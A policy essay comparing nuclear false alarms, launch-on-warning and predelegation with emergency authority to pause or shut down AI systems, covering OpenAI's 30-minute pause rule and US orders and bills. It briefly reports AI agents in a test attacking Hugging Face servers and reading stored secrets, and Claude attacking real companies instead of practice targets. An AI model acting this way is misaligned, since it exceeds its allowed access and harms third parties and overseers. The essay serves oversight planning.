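The comparison with markets is weaker for ships and aircraft, which need time to move and reload, so a clash between them cannot spread as fast as a price change. Cyberattacks can spread that fast, and they are harder for either side to observe. Even if the other side does nothing, a government can make its own machines less likely to start a spiral. It could, for instance, let a drone return fire once and then require a person's approval for anything more, although some commanders would object to the handicap.

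Two governments could agree on a halt in advance without an authority above them. They would need a trigger that both can observe, such as a shot fired or a ship crossing a line, and a way to check that the other side has stopped. The American exchanges had regulators to enforce their agreement in 2020, but rival states would have to rely on each side's fear of what happens if the halt fails. They would also have to agree on when the halt ends. A stock exchange can set a timer for 15 minutes, but two armed forces would probably have to talk before either felt safe to resume normal operations.

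## Acting on a warning that may be false

A government facing an AI emergency might have to act before it knows whether a warning is true. This would be a milder form of a problem that the United States and Russia face with nuclear weapons. Both still keep some missiles ready to fire within minutes, because an attack might destroy them on the ground, and nobody can recall a missile launched on a false warning. Some other emergency measures are easier to undo. For example, a stock exchange that halts trading by mistake can reopen fifteen minutes later.

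### Launch on warning

Launch on warning is a posture in which a country can fire its nuclear missiles when sensors report an attack, before any warhead lands. The alternative is to ride out the attack and retaliate afterwards. People use the term "launch under attack" inconsistently. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff gave it the same definition as launch on warning, according to the National Security Archive (2019), which publishes declassified documents. The Strategic Air Command, which ran America's bombers and land-based missiles, used it to mean waiting for confirmation of the attack before launching. Russian experts commonly use it to mean a launch after the first nuclear explosions. A faulty warning computer is much less likely to cause that kind of launch.

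A missile from Russia would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast might take half as long, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021). *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) describes most of the steps in this rough timetable for the 30-minute flight.

| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| Under 1 | Satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines |
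| First few | Warning centres assess the data and call senior officials |
| About 10 | Ground radars pick up the missiles |
| 13 to 23 | The president hears the options and decides |
| 23 to 30 | The order goes out, and American missiles leave their silos and climb |
| About 30 | The first warheads land |

The estimate that the president has ten minutes assumes that briefing takes three minutes after the radars report, and that American missiles need seven minutes after the decision to reach high altitude. The result is close to the usual estimate of less than ten minutes. The seven-minute figure comes from a 1975 study by the research organisation RAND. A president could decide sooner, before the radars had confirmed anything. If a submarine missile arrives after 15 minutes, only eight minutes remain for detection, assessment and decision together.

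This timetable leaves almost no time for consultation, even between allies. When Britain asked for an agreed procedure in 1958, the State Department official Robert Fearey thought there "might be time" to discuss whether a warning was accurate. The United States promised only to decide in light of the circumstances.

### Whether to fire early

An enemy knows where the missile silos are, so a surprise attack could destroy many of them. If it expects the missiles to be launched before its warheads arrive, it has less reason to attack. Harold Brown, later Jimmy Carter's defence secretary, argued in 1970 that launch on warning would make a Soviet attack on the missile fields "relatively risky and unattractive". Under Ronald Reagan, official policy was to avoid relying on launch on warning while keeping Moscow unsure whether Washington would use it. An American policy review quoted by NTI, a non-profit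 organisation, also concluded that lowering the alert could tempt an enemy to strike before the United States had raised it again.

Critics doubted both the warnings and the military value of acting on them. William Odom, a military adviser in Carter's White House, wrote in 1979 that the sensors were not good enough and that the American missiles would hit silos the Soviets had already emptied. Paul Nitze, a veteran official, called launch on warning "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, had practised the procedure about a hundred times. In *Loose Cannons*, Blair (2020) considers it infeasible as well as unsafe, because neither the warning system nor the command system is reliable enough.

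Defenders of the land-based missiles reply that a president doesn't have to hurry. The Heritage Foundation's *Our ICBMs Are Not On “Hair Trigger” Alert* points out that the president can wait for a detonation and still retaliate. If so, the country has little need to fire early. The remaining benefit of being able to do so is that an enemy can't be sure the president would wait. A president could preserve most of that uncertainty by keeping the option without intending to use it, but might still use it out of fear.

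### The false alarms

| Date | Cause | Length | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | Simulated attack data entered the live American warning system | 8 minutes, or 6 in some accounts | Satellites and radars showed no attack |
| 3 June 1980 | A faulty chip put false missile counts into American messages | 32 minutes | Sensors showed nothing, and command posts saw different numbers |
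| 6 June 1980 | The same chip | 17 minutes | The warning centre had no confidence in the displays |
| 26 September 1983 | Soviet satellites mistook sunlight on clouds for missile launches | About a quarter of an hour | The duty officer doubted the report, and radars saw nothing |
| 25 January 1995 | Russian radar crews took a Norwegian research rocket for a possible submarine missile | Several minutes | The rocket's path led away from Russia |

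In November 1979 ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, though the president was not aboard. The figure of eight minutes comes from the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*. Officers checked the raw satellite data and called the radar stations, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. The press reported that somebody had loaded a training tape by mistake. But Hartinger (1980), who commanded NORAD, the American-Canadian warning centre, could not tell whether a person, a computer or both had caused the fault, which months of tests had failed to reproduce.

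In June 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip at NORAD caused a false warning of a missile attack. NORAD constantly sent messages to other command posts to check that the lines worked. These messages had the same format as a real warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles, and the chip turned some of the zeros into twos. The screen at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles, then 200, and its bomber crews had orders to start their engines in less than two minutes. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Defense Secretary Brown to President Carter, explains that NORAD's own screens showed no false data because they received their information by another route. Engineers then changed the software to catch a repeat, but the change did not stop a second false alarm three days after the first.

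One of these alarms woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning. His military assistant told him that 2,200 missiles were on their way. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning the president when he got another call saying that other warning systems had detected no launches. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) dates the alarm to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980.

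The Soviet alarm of 1983 came at a more dangerous time, less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner. A new satellite system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, thought the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with only five, and he reported a malfunction. In 1995 a Norwegian rocket set off an alarm in Russia. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time, though some specialists doubt that the alarm was as serious as he made it sound.

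Most alarms never got that far. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report to the US Senate, counted the conference calls in which command posts evaluated warning data. There were 1,544 routine calls and 78 about possible threats to North America in 1979, then 2,159 routine calls and 69 about possible threats in the first half of 1980. Officers therefore considered a possible threat about every four days. Only four incidents in those 18 months led to a "threat assessment conference", which brought in more senior officers. Besides the test data and the chip, the causes were a falling rocket body and a real Soviet training launch. No incident had ever led to a "missile attack conference", the stage that brings in the president.

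Cancelling a false alarm can take much longer than recognising one. On 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii displayed a warning of an incoming ballistic missile. American communications regulators found that the employee who sent it had mistaken a drill for a real attack, partly because the drill recording included the words "this is not a drill". The state's emergency agency confirmed with the military within about three minutes that there was no missile. But it had prepared only a missile warning in advance, not a message to cancel one. It emailed a correction after 18 minutes and sent one to phones after 38.

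### How far to believe an alarm

Suppose a detector catches 99 per cent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one quiet day in a thousand. Suppose also that one real attack is likely in 10,000 days, or about 27 years. In that time the detector will give about ten false alarms and one true one, so any given alarm has only about a 9 per cent chance of being real. If $p$ is the daily chance of an attack, $s$ the share of attacks detected and $f$ the daily rate of false alarms, then

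$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{sp}{sp + f(1-p)} = \frac{0.000099}{0.000099 + 0.0009999} \approx 0.09$$

The example assumes that the detector raises few false alarms. Four threat assessment conferences in 18 months is one every 137 days. At that rate of false alarms, the chance that an alarm is real falls to a little over 1 per cent.

The chance that an alarm is real depends heavily on $p$. If a crisis raises the daily chance of an attack to one in a hundred, the original detector's alarm has a 91 per cent chance of being real, even though the detector is no more accurate. This makes a false alarm most dangerous in a crisis, when officials are right to take alarms more seriously. They may also overestimate how likely an attack is, which would make them overconfident in the alarm.

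A second sensor helps a lot if its errors are independent of the first sensor's. Suppose it has the same error rates, and officials believe an attack is under way only if both sensors report one. Both will give a false alarm on one quiet day in a million, so a joint alarm has a 99 per cent chance of being real. But the pair will miss about 2 per cent of attacks, up from 1 per cent with a single sensor.

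Now suppose that a share $q$ of each sensor's false alarms comes from a cause that sets off both. The chance of a joint false alarm on a quiet day becomes

$$qf + (1-q)^2f^2$$

| Share of false alarms with a common cause | Chance that a joint alarm is real |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 90% |
| 1 in 10 | 49% |
| All | 9% |

If only a tenth of the false alarms have a cause common to both sensors, a warning from both is about as likely to be false as true. The second sensor adds no information if all the false alarms have a common cause.

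The American missile warning system combines satellites that detect heat with radars that detect objects, because few things can fool both. In June 1980, by contrast, the screens at several command posts depended on one faulty part at NORAD. The part inserted twos into the missile counts at random, so the command posts saw different numbers. This helped because if they had all seen 200 missiles, officers might have mistaken one error for several confirmations.

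### Safeguards that cause failures

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argues in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that adding safeguards to a complicated system can create new ways for it to fail. During the Cuban missile crisis, one such safeguard led to a false alarm. The United States had hurriedly turned a radar in New Jersey towards Cuba for extra warning, and on 28 October 1962 the radar's operators reported a missile on its way to Florida. They had been running a test tape that simulated a launch from Cuba when a satellite came over the horizon, and they confused the two.

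The events of June 1980 fit his argument well. The false numbers came in messages meant to check that the warning system worked. The officer in charge at the Pentagon then called a threat assessment conference, partly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But under standing procedures, such a conference prompted the Pacific Command's airborne command post to prepare for take-off. It took off even after NORAD had confirmed there was no attack.

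Optimists reply that people caught all these errors. Hart and Goldwater conclude that the incidents did not bring the United States close to nuclear war, because people corrected the electronic system's mistakes. A writer for Warrior Maven, a defence website, considers claims of a near miss "greatly exaggerated" and points out that nobody ever convened a missile attack conference.

Several steps still separated the alarms of 1979 and 1980 from a launch. Starting a bomber's engines is a reversible precaution, and Strategic Air Command had good reason to do it early. But a short run of successes is weak evidence of how often the safeguards would fail. If officials handled four serious alarms correctly, and each had the same independent chance of going wrong, that chance could have been as high as 53 per cent and four successes in a row would still happen one time in twenty. The true figure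 was surely far lower, because officers had other evidence in each case, but the number of successes alone cannot prove that.

Luck may also have contributed to these successes. In 1979 relations were calm enough for officers to doubt the warning from the start, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. An unrelated Soviet missile test in the same few minutes could have produced satellite data that seemed to confirm the simulated attack. Petrov's case is better evidence for the optimists because he resisted an alarm at a tense moment, but it is less reassuring because his success depended on his own doubts about the equipment.

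Engineers learned from the failures. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) reports that NORAD stopped using warning messages to test its lines and built a separate test site for $16 million. A later GAO review shows that Congress's auditors were still reporting false events in 1985. Sagan would expect this, since new equipment brings new faults. An optimist could answer that a warning system with no false alarms would probably miss real attacks.

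### Warnings about AI

False alarms should be more common for AI emergencies than for missile launches. A missile launch gives off a great deal of heat, and few other events look quite like it. An AI system attacking a foreign network may leave only strange log entries and unexpected traffic, as a human criminal or a badly configured program would. Nobody has enough experience to estimate the base rate of serious AI emergencies, so a government that put its own numbers into the formula would mostly be guessing.

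Both fields are familiar with the problem of confusing tests with reality. In 1979 NORAD's computers presented a simulated attack as real, and in 2026 Anthropic's Claude attacked real companies instead of practice targets. Both times, the test was connected to the outside world in a way its organisers had not intended. NORAD's remedy, a separate test site, would also suit AI companies as long as the site stays isolated.

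Independent confirmation is also hard to get. Two companies may report the same attack because both use the same security software, or because one has read the other's report. If both use the same AI model to look for intruders, they may share its mistakes. Nuclear warning could have the same problem, since the United States may add machine learning to its nuclear command systems, according to War on the Rocks. If a single model interpreted data from both satellites and radars, its mistakes could affect two otherwise independent sources of warning.

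Even a correct alarm leaves open who was responsible and whether they meant it. Suppose an AI system breaks into a Chinese power company. Beijing is 90 per cent sure that the intrusion is real. If it is real, Beijing puts the chance that the system is American at 80 per cent, and if the system is American, the chance that Washington ordered the attack at 20 per cent. The chance of a deliberate American attack is then

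$$0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 \approx 0.14$$

An official who hears only that experts are 90 per cent sure of an attack could badly overreact. Experts should say separately how sure they are that an incident happened, that the United States caused it, and that it was deliberate. Better sensors would raise confidence in the first judgement and perhaps the second, but they can do little to show Beijing what Washington intended.

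### "Is this yours?"

The American working paper of December 1962 that led to the hotline between Washington and Moscow warned that governments could mistake accidents or unauthorised acts for deliberate ones (Stanley Center for Peace and Security, 2020). In 1976 the two governments agreed on a set of coded messages. *Communications Between the US and USSR in Time of Crisis* (Drennon, 1977) attaches the text. "ATOM 222" meant that one side had detected unidentified objects on its warning system and wanted an urgent explanation. "ATOM 444" meant that a missile without a nuclear warhead had gone astray. Both sides already had the full text that each code stood for, so nobody needed to draft or translate a message.

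Sending a short message took about five minutes, and translating an incoming one took about ten. A question and answer in ordinary language would take at least 15 minutes, plus the time Moscow needed to find out what had happened. If Washington sent its question as soon as its radars picked up the missiles, ten minutes after launch, the answer would come 25 minutes after launch at the earliest, when the president's time to decide would already have run out.

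The nuclear record only modestly supports the idea that a quick denial prevents disaster. In the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980, officers could check their own sensors faster than they could have asked Moscow. An answer from Moscow would have been more useful in March 1980, when the Soviets had actually launched missiles in a training exercise and one looked as if it might reach part of Oregon. In 1995 Norway told Russia about a rocket launch in advance, but the notice did not reach the people watching the radar.

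A country that has a false alarm may also need to explain it to the other side. In 1980 journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see American forces going on alert and start preparing their own, causing a chain reaction. An official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones. A message that the alert was a mistake would have addressed this danger directly. But the main exchange about the false alarm of November 1979 took place days afterward, when Leonid Brezhnev complained that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger" and the US government sent a reply that one of its own advisers thought gratuitously insulting.

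A quick answer should be more useful in an AI emergency than in a missile attack. No sensor can establish whether a foreign AI company has lost control of a system, but the company itself may be able to tell within minutes. The government asking can also usually risk waiting for the answer. Beijing could disconnect the power company's computers while Washington investigated, whereas a president waiting for Moscow's reply might lose the missiles in the silos.

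One objection is that a guilty government will lie. On 18 October 1962, the Soviet foreign minister assured John F. Kennedy in person that Soviet aid to Cuba was defensive, but Kennedy already had photographs of the missiles. If Washington would deny an attack whether or not it was responsible, its denial should not change Beijing's estimate of 14 per cent.

An answer that Beijing can check is more useful. Washington might name the server the system was running on, supply the logs and promise to shut it down at a stated time. Suppose an innocent American government could provide convincing evidence within an hour 80 per cent of the time, and a guilty one could fake it 10 per cent of the time. If the evidence arrives, the chance of a deliberate attack falls to

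$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.14}{0.1 \times 0.14 + 0.8 \times 0.86} \approx 0.02$$

If it does not arrive, the chance rises to about 42 per cent. A guilty government could fake logs, but it could not fake a shutdown that Beijing sees for itself, so it would have to stop the attack to be believed. A government trying to cause a blackout would have little reason to agree to that, though a thief who had already copied the data would lose nothing by agreeing.

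If governments have promised to answer warnings quickly, silence looks more suspicious, and a disorganised but innocent government may look guilty. The official who takes the call therefore needs permission in advance to get evidence from the AI company and share it with the government that called.

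## Giving emergency authority in advance

Predelegation means giving a subordinate authority in advance to take a serious step without asking again. For example, an engineer might be allowed to stop a dangerous test at 3 a.m. without waking an executive. Predelegation shortens the decision time, $c$, but a person still decides, unlike in automation, where a program would stop the test by itself.

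Predelegation also differs from succession to command. When an American president dies, the vice-president becomes president, with every power of the office. A president who predelegates stays in office and passes on one power, under stated conditions. Authority is separate from physical ability. British submarine crews can fire their missiles without a code from London, but that does not mean they are allowed to.

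### Eisenhower's instructions

The best-documented case is the United States' advance authorisation of nuclear weapons use. In 1956 the National Security Council left any such authorisation to the president (Wellerstein 2020, *NSC 5602/1, "Basic National Security Policy"*). Dwight Eisenhower first granted it for air defence (Burr 2001). Soviet bombers might have reached their targets while officers were still trying to reach the president, and American plans relied on thousands of nuclear weapons to shoot them down (National Security Archive 2010, *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements*).

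A February 1957 draft allowed commanders to use only the size and number of nuclear weapons they needed, only against necessary military targets, and required them to tell the president immediately afterwards (The President and the Bomb's *“Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons” (Draft)*). In late 1959 Eisenhower approved broader instructions for top commanders, which stayed secret until the 1990s (the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998)). Commanders were most likely to use this authority after a nuclear attack that had made immediate communication with the president impossible, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*.

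John F. Kennedy inherited these instructions in January 1961. Within days his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, warned him that a commander who faced a substantial Russian military action and could not reach the president "could start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Kennedy nevertheless seems to have kept the instructions, as did Lyndon Johnson.

Notes of a White House meeting in October 1968 show another flaw. If the president died or disappeared during an attack, the instructions called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, even if only one of them had attacked, and even if the attack was an accident. Johnson approved a change that allowed a limited response. The old instructions, written for the worst case, were far too broad for anything smaller.

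The National Security Archive concludes that presidents hoped predelegation would reduce the danger of an all-out nuclear exchange. An enemy would have less reason to try to kill the president if doing so could not prevent retaliation. The Archive also concludes that presidents accepted almost automatic nuclear use against incoming bombers but tried to prevent impulsive use elsewhere.

### Always and never

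The political scientist Peter Feaver calls the underlying problem the "always/never" dilemma in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992). Nuclear weapons must always work when the proper authority orders their use, and must never work otherwise. Measures that help meet one requirement tend to undermine the other. Predelegation makes retaliation more certain after an attack on the leadership, but it also increases the number of people who could start a war by mistake.

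Coded locks work against predelegation, because crews cannot arm a locked weapon without the code. A commander with predelegated authority also needs a way to get the code to them. In 1962 Kennedy ordered the locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, where he worried that allied troops or a rogue officer might seize one. Bruce Blair, the former launch officer, said that the Air Force kept the codes for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until 1977 so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this.

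In Britain, each new prime minister writes by hand to the commanders of the country's four missile submarines, telling them what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. A commander opens the letter only after concluding that this has happened. According to the historian Peter Hennessy, one of the checks is whether BBC Radio 4 is still on the air. The practice is public, but the contents are secret. Officials destroy the letters unread when the prime minister leaves office. A prime minister who orders retaliation is giving a conditional order. Reportedly, the prime minister can instead tell the commander to use their own judgement, which is predelegation in the full sense.

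The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, which came into service in 1985, could send launch orders to missiles using special command rockets. Former Soviet officers told the journalist David Hoffman, who published their account in *The Dead Hand* (2009), that the leadership had to switch the system on in a crisis. If it then lost contact with the leaders and sensors detected nuclear explosions, a small crew in a deep bunker could decide whether to launch. Perimeter is often described as a doomsday machine that would have fired by itself, but the Soviets had considered a fully automatic version and rejected it. A Russian commander said in 2011 that Perimeter still existed, but how it works today is not publicly known.

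Perimeter may have made a hasty launch less likely. A Soviet leader who trusted it could wait to see whether a warning was false, knowing that somebody would retaliate if it was true. Delegating authority in advance can therefore give leaders more time to decide, as well as letting their subordinates act faster.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

AI companies face a milder version of the dilemma, because a stop must always work when someone orders it, but an unnecessary stop is usually bearable. OpenAI's 30-minute rule, announced in August 2026, is a form of predelegation, because OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity themselves unless they can show that a severe alert is false.

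The rule shifts the burden of proof to those who want to continue a test. The staff who let the test continue in June saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, if the alert had counted as severe, not knowing what the agents' messages meant would have been a reason to pause.

Alerting staff adds an earlier delay. The monitoring tools should do this within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), so an hour could pass between detection and pause. In that hour, agents would take about 160 actions at the average pace of the July attack, or about 320 at the pace of their busiest day.

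An hour would still be much faster than OpenAI's response on 19 July. A pause 30 minutes after that day's alert would have come about two hours before the agents were reading the company's stored secrets.

OpenAI has also drawn up clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. It makes sense to let any responder stop a run but only a few senior people restart it. A needless stop wastes some computing time, but this arrangement prevents an overconfident engineer from restarting the run alone.

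OpenAI's end goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". That would replace predelegation with automation and save the 30 minutes, but nobody would be there to notice if the monitor made an obvious mistake. The present rule is also only a company policy, which OpenAI can change and other companies do not have to copy.

### What governments can order today

The American government has already forced a company to withdraw AI models within hours, using a law that Congress wrote for other purposes. At 1 p.m. on 12 June 2026, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull its new models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models* (2026), which cites Axios. That night the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals anywhere from using the models. Anthropic shut off both for all customers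 to ensure compliance, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

The order was an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that it needs an export licence. The Commerce Department has often sent such letters to makers of chips and chip-making equipment, usually about particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

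Its legal basis is doubtful. Under American rules, showing a controlled technology to a foreigner can count as exporting it, but only if the technology itself is released. Someone who sends Claude a question receives an answer, not the model's weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers it "a considerable stretch" to call that a release. The government could reply that rivals can use a model's answers to train a copy. But the same rules exempt finished software from this kind of control, even though skilled people can sometimes reconstruct its source code.

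Export law would also have been little use in the July incident, because it controls who may receive a technology, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI's own tests. The Future Society, a non-profit, points out that there is no federal plan for what should happen when a system crosses a dangerous threshold.

Other governments have somewhat clearer powers, though not necessarily faster ones. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to require companies to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model in the EU, and to fine those that refuse. Chinese regulators can order a company to suspend a public AI service in serious cases. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Chinese guidelines from 2025 also sort AI security incidents into four levels of severity. Companies can use these levels to decide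 beforehand how strongly to react. The EU and Chinese powers concern products and services on the market, so they are poorly suited to an internal test.

### The American bills

In early December 2026, Congress was considering three main bills on advanced AI. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. An earlier and narrower bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give that power to the Department of Homeland Security.

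| Bill | Power to stop a model | Timing and limits |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Commerce Secretary can suspend or restrict development, release or internal use | Provisional order lasts 45 days, final order 90 days |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval needed before release | Works mainly before release |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Commerce Secretary can issue emergency halting orders and block release | Emergency orders available almost at once, most other measures after 18 months |
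| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Secretary can order a slowdown or shutdown | Must consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence |

The July version of the FRONTIER Act, which its sponsor has since revised, sets out the procedure in the most detail. The Commerce Secretary could issue a provisional order after a preliminary finding of "imminent catastrophic risk", according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem, but the Secretary could skip both if the danger was too close to wait. A final order would need a written finding, and the Secretary could renew the order only after making a new finding. Breaking an order could cost a company $10 million per violation per day.

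The same version has a slow step before the order. Licensed outside auditors would check the largest companies, and an auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have up to 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary. In July, the agents took over several of Hugging Face's server clusters in a fraction of that time. A one-hour deadline for a first phone call, with the paperwork to follow, would better suit an imminent risk.

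The SAFE AI Act might also shorten detection and assessment, because it would place government evaluators inside the companies. Its sponsors describe its emergency power as "targeted" and meant for models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The evaluators would probably start work long after the power to halt takes effect, and until then the Secretary would have to rely on the companies' own accounts.

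The Kill Switch Act is the only one of these bills that focuses on whether developers are physically able to stop their systems. It would require them to keep the technical means to slow, suspend or shut down those systems, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Without this requirement, a company ordered to stop its system might have no quick way to do so.

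These emergency powers go to cabinet secretaries, who may be asleep or on a plane when an alarm comes in. A secretary may therefore need to delegate authority in advance, as Eisenhower did to his commanders. American courts generally presume that the head of a department can delegate powers to subordinates unless the law says otherwise, so a secretary could authorise a duty officer to order a pause of, say, 24 hours and keep the power to order anything longer. In 2024 Wasil and colleagues urged the government to settle which agency was responsible for what in an AI emergency. Congress has yet to do so, and different bills name Commerce and Homeland Security.

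### When acting early is worth the cost

A duty officer with this authority needs a rule for using it. Let $p$ be the probability that the emergency is real, $B$ the loss that acting would avert if it is, and $C$ the cost of acting. Acting is better than doing nothing if

$$pB > C$$

Suppose pausing a model costs $10 million and would avert $1 billion of damage in a real emergency. The officer should pause the model if $p$ is above $10 million divided by $1 billion, or 1 per cent. An alarm with a 9 per cent chance of being real, like the one in the missile example, would easily justify a pause.

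Now suppose the officer could instead delete every copy of the model, and that training a replacement would cost $500 million. Deletion would also avert the $1 billion of damage, but it makes sense only if $p$ is above 50 per cent. If a pause is available and would avert $900 million of the damage, deletion would avert at most $100 million more, at an extra cost of about $500 million, so it isn't worth doing even when the emergency is certain.

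| Step | Cost | Loss averted | Act if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | $10 million | $1 billion | 1% |
| Deletion, if a pause is impossible | $500 million | $1 billion | 50% |
| Deletion on top of a pause | $500 million | $100 million more | Never |

The rule compares acting with never acting, but the officer can often investigate first. Suppose a pause is impossible, the alarm has a 60 per cent chance of being real, and an hour's investigation would show whether it is. A real emergency would do $100 million of damage in that hour. Deleting at once is worth $0.6 \times 1{,}000 - 500 = 100$ million dollars on average. Waiting and then deleting only if the alarm is real is worth $0.6 \times (1{,}000 - 100 - 500) = 240$ million. The officer should therefore wait, even though the rule favours deleting at once.

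In general, if waiting allows damage of $h$ in a real emergency, acting now beats waiting when

$$ph > (1-p)C$$

In the example, the hour would have to cost more than $333 million before immediate deletion was the better choice.

The same formula favours pausing first and investigating afterwards when a short pause is cheap. If a full day's pause costs $10 million and the cost builds up evenly, half an hour costs about $208,000. With a 5 per cent chance that the alarm is real, pausing immediately is better than investigating for half an hour first if a real emergency could do more than about $4 million of damage in that time. OpenAI's rule lets responders investigate first, which suits alerts below that threshold. For faster or more destructive events, the formula supports OpenAI's goal of an automatic stop, at least where restarting is easy.

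These results depend on whose losses count. A company that would bear only a tenth of the $1 billion would find a pause worthwhile at 10 per cent, not 1 per cent. A government official would be too ready to order a pause, because the official's department pays none of the $10 million. Making companies liable for the damage would correct their bias, and compensating them for mistaken orders might correct the official's.

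Estimates of both the probabilities and the damage will mostly be guesses. The rule is still useful because the threshold for a pause that causes little disruption is so low that an officer doesn't need a precise estimate. The officer would order the pause whether the chance was 5 or 20 per cent.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

A pause in AI training is reversible, unlike a missile launch. In the rule's terms, a mistaken launch could kill hundreds of millions of people, while a justified one might prevent very little harm, because the enemy's warheads would already be on their way. The reasons for caution about delegating nuclear launch authority in advance are therefore weak reasons for refusing to let an engineer pause a training run.

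The reason for delegating also differs. Eisenhower's commanders were supposed to act alone chiefly when they could not reach the president. The engineer can usually reach an AI company's executives by phone, but would act without them because the call and the discussion take too long. The engineer can report to them as soon as the pause begins, and they can reverse it within minutes if they disagree.

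The comparison is closer for stops that do lasting damage. Cutting off a system that controls a chemical plant or guides a surgeon may cause harm that restarting it would not repair. An attacker who gained control of a stop button could also shut down a service that millions of people use. As a counterpart to coded locks, a company could require two people to confirm any stop that affects customers, while letting a single engineer stop an internal test.

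### Abuse of power

The June order shows why companies fear emergency powers. Anthropic was already in conflict with the government, which had designated it a supply-chain risk in February. According to the White House, officials had also threatened export controls a couple of weeks before the order, after learning that an organisation abroad with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to a Mythos model (Axios, *They screwed us*, 2026). Anthropic said in a statement that the immediate trigger was a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (MLex, 2026).

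Anthropic regarded the weakness as narrow and thought the same standard would stop nearly all new models. It did not directly accuse the government of retaliation. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", as quoted in Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026). The letter was secret, and outsiders had no way to tell whether it was motivated by a real concern or a grudge.

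The July version of the FRONTIER Act deals with much of this. An order would have to state its reasons and the conditions for ending it. The company could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary had to justify the order, and could then go to court. Congress would receive a copy of the order. No federal official could use another law to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. This should prevent a repeat of June on those grounds, though an official might still cite a different danger.

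These protections mostly take effect after the model is offline. The government lifted its controls on Anthropic after 18 days, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), but a provisional order under the bill could last 45 days. A first order of perhaps three days would limit the damage from a bad decision and still cover most fast emergencies.

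A high threshold is another way to prevent abuse, but it can block justified orders. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October would let the government block a release that imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. One compromise, based on the cost rule, would be to require only a reasonable suspicion for a day's pause and much stronger evidence for a longer halt.

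### False alarms and innocent victims

With a threshold of 1 per cent, if every alarm has just that probability of being real, 99 out of 100 pauses will be mistakes. Those 99 will cost $990 million in total, slightly less than the $1 billion in damage that the hundredth will avert. But after 99 needless interruptions, the engineers may start dismissing alerts without looking at them. A rule that requires a pause unless somebody proves the alarm false is vulnerable to this, because a tired responder can always find some reason to call it false.

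Smaller pauses would cause less disruption and resentment. For example, a company could cut a suspicious run's connection to the outside world and let the rest of its work continue. The company could also have someone who did not handle the alerts review a sample of the dismissed ones. If those reviews keep finding real problems, responders are dismissing alerts too readily, and if almost no alerts turn out to be real, the monitor needs fixing.

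Shutdowns also hurt people who had nothing to do with the emergency. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes how the loss of Anthropic's models in June frustrated cybersecurity and technology firms. Such models were becoming useful for finding and fixing software flaws, so a shutdown meant to stop an attack could also take tools away from some of the defenders.

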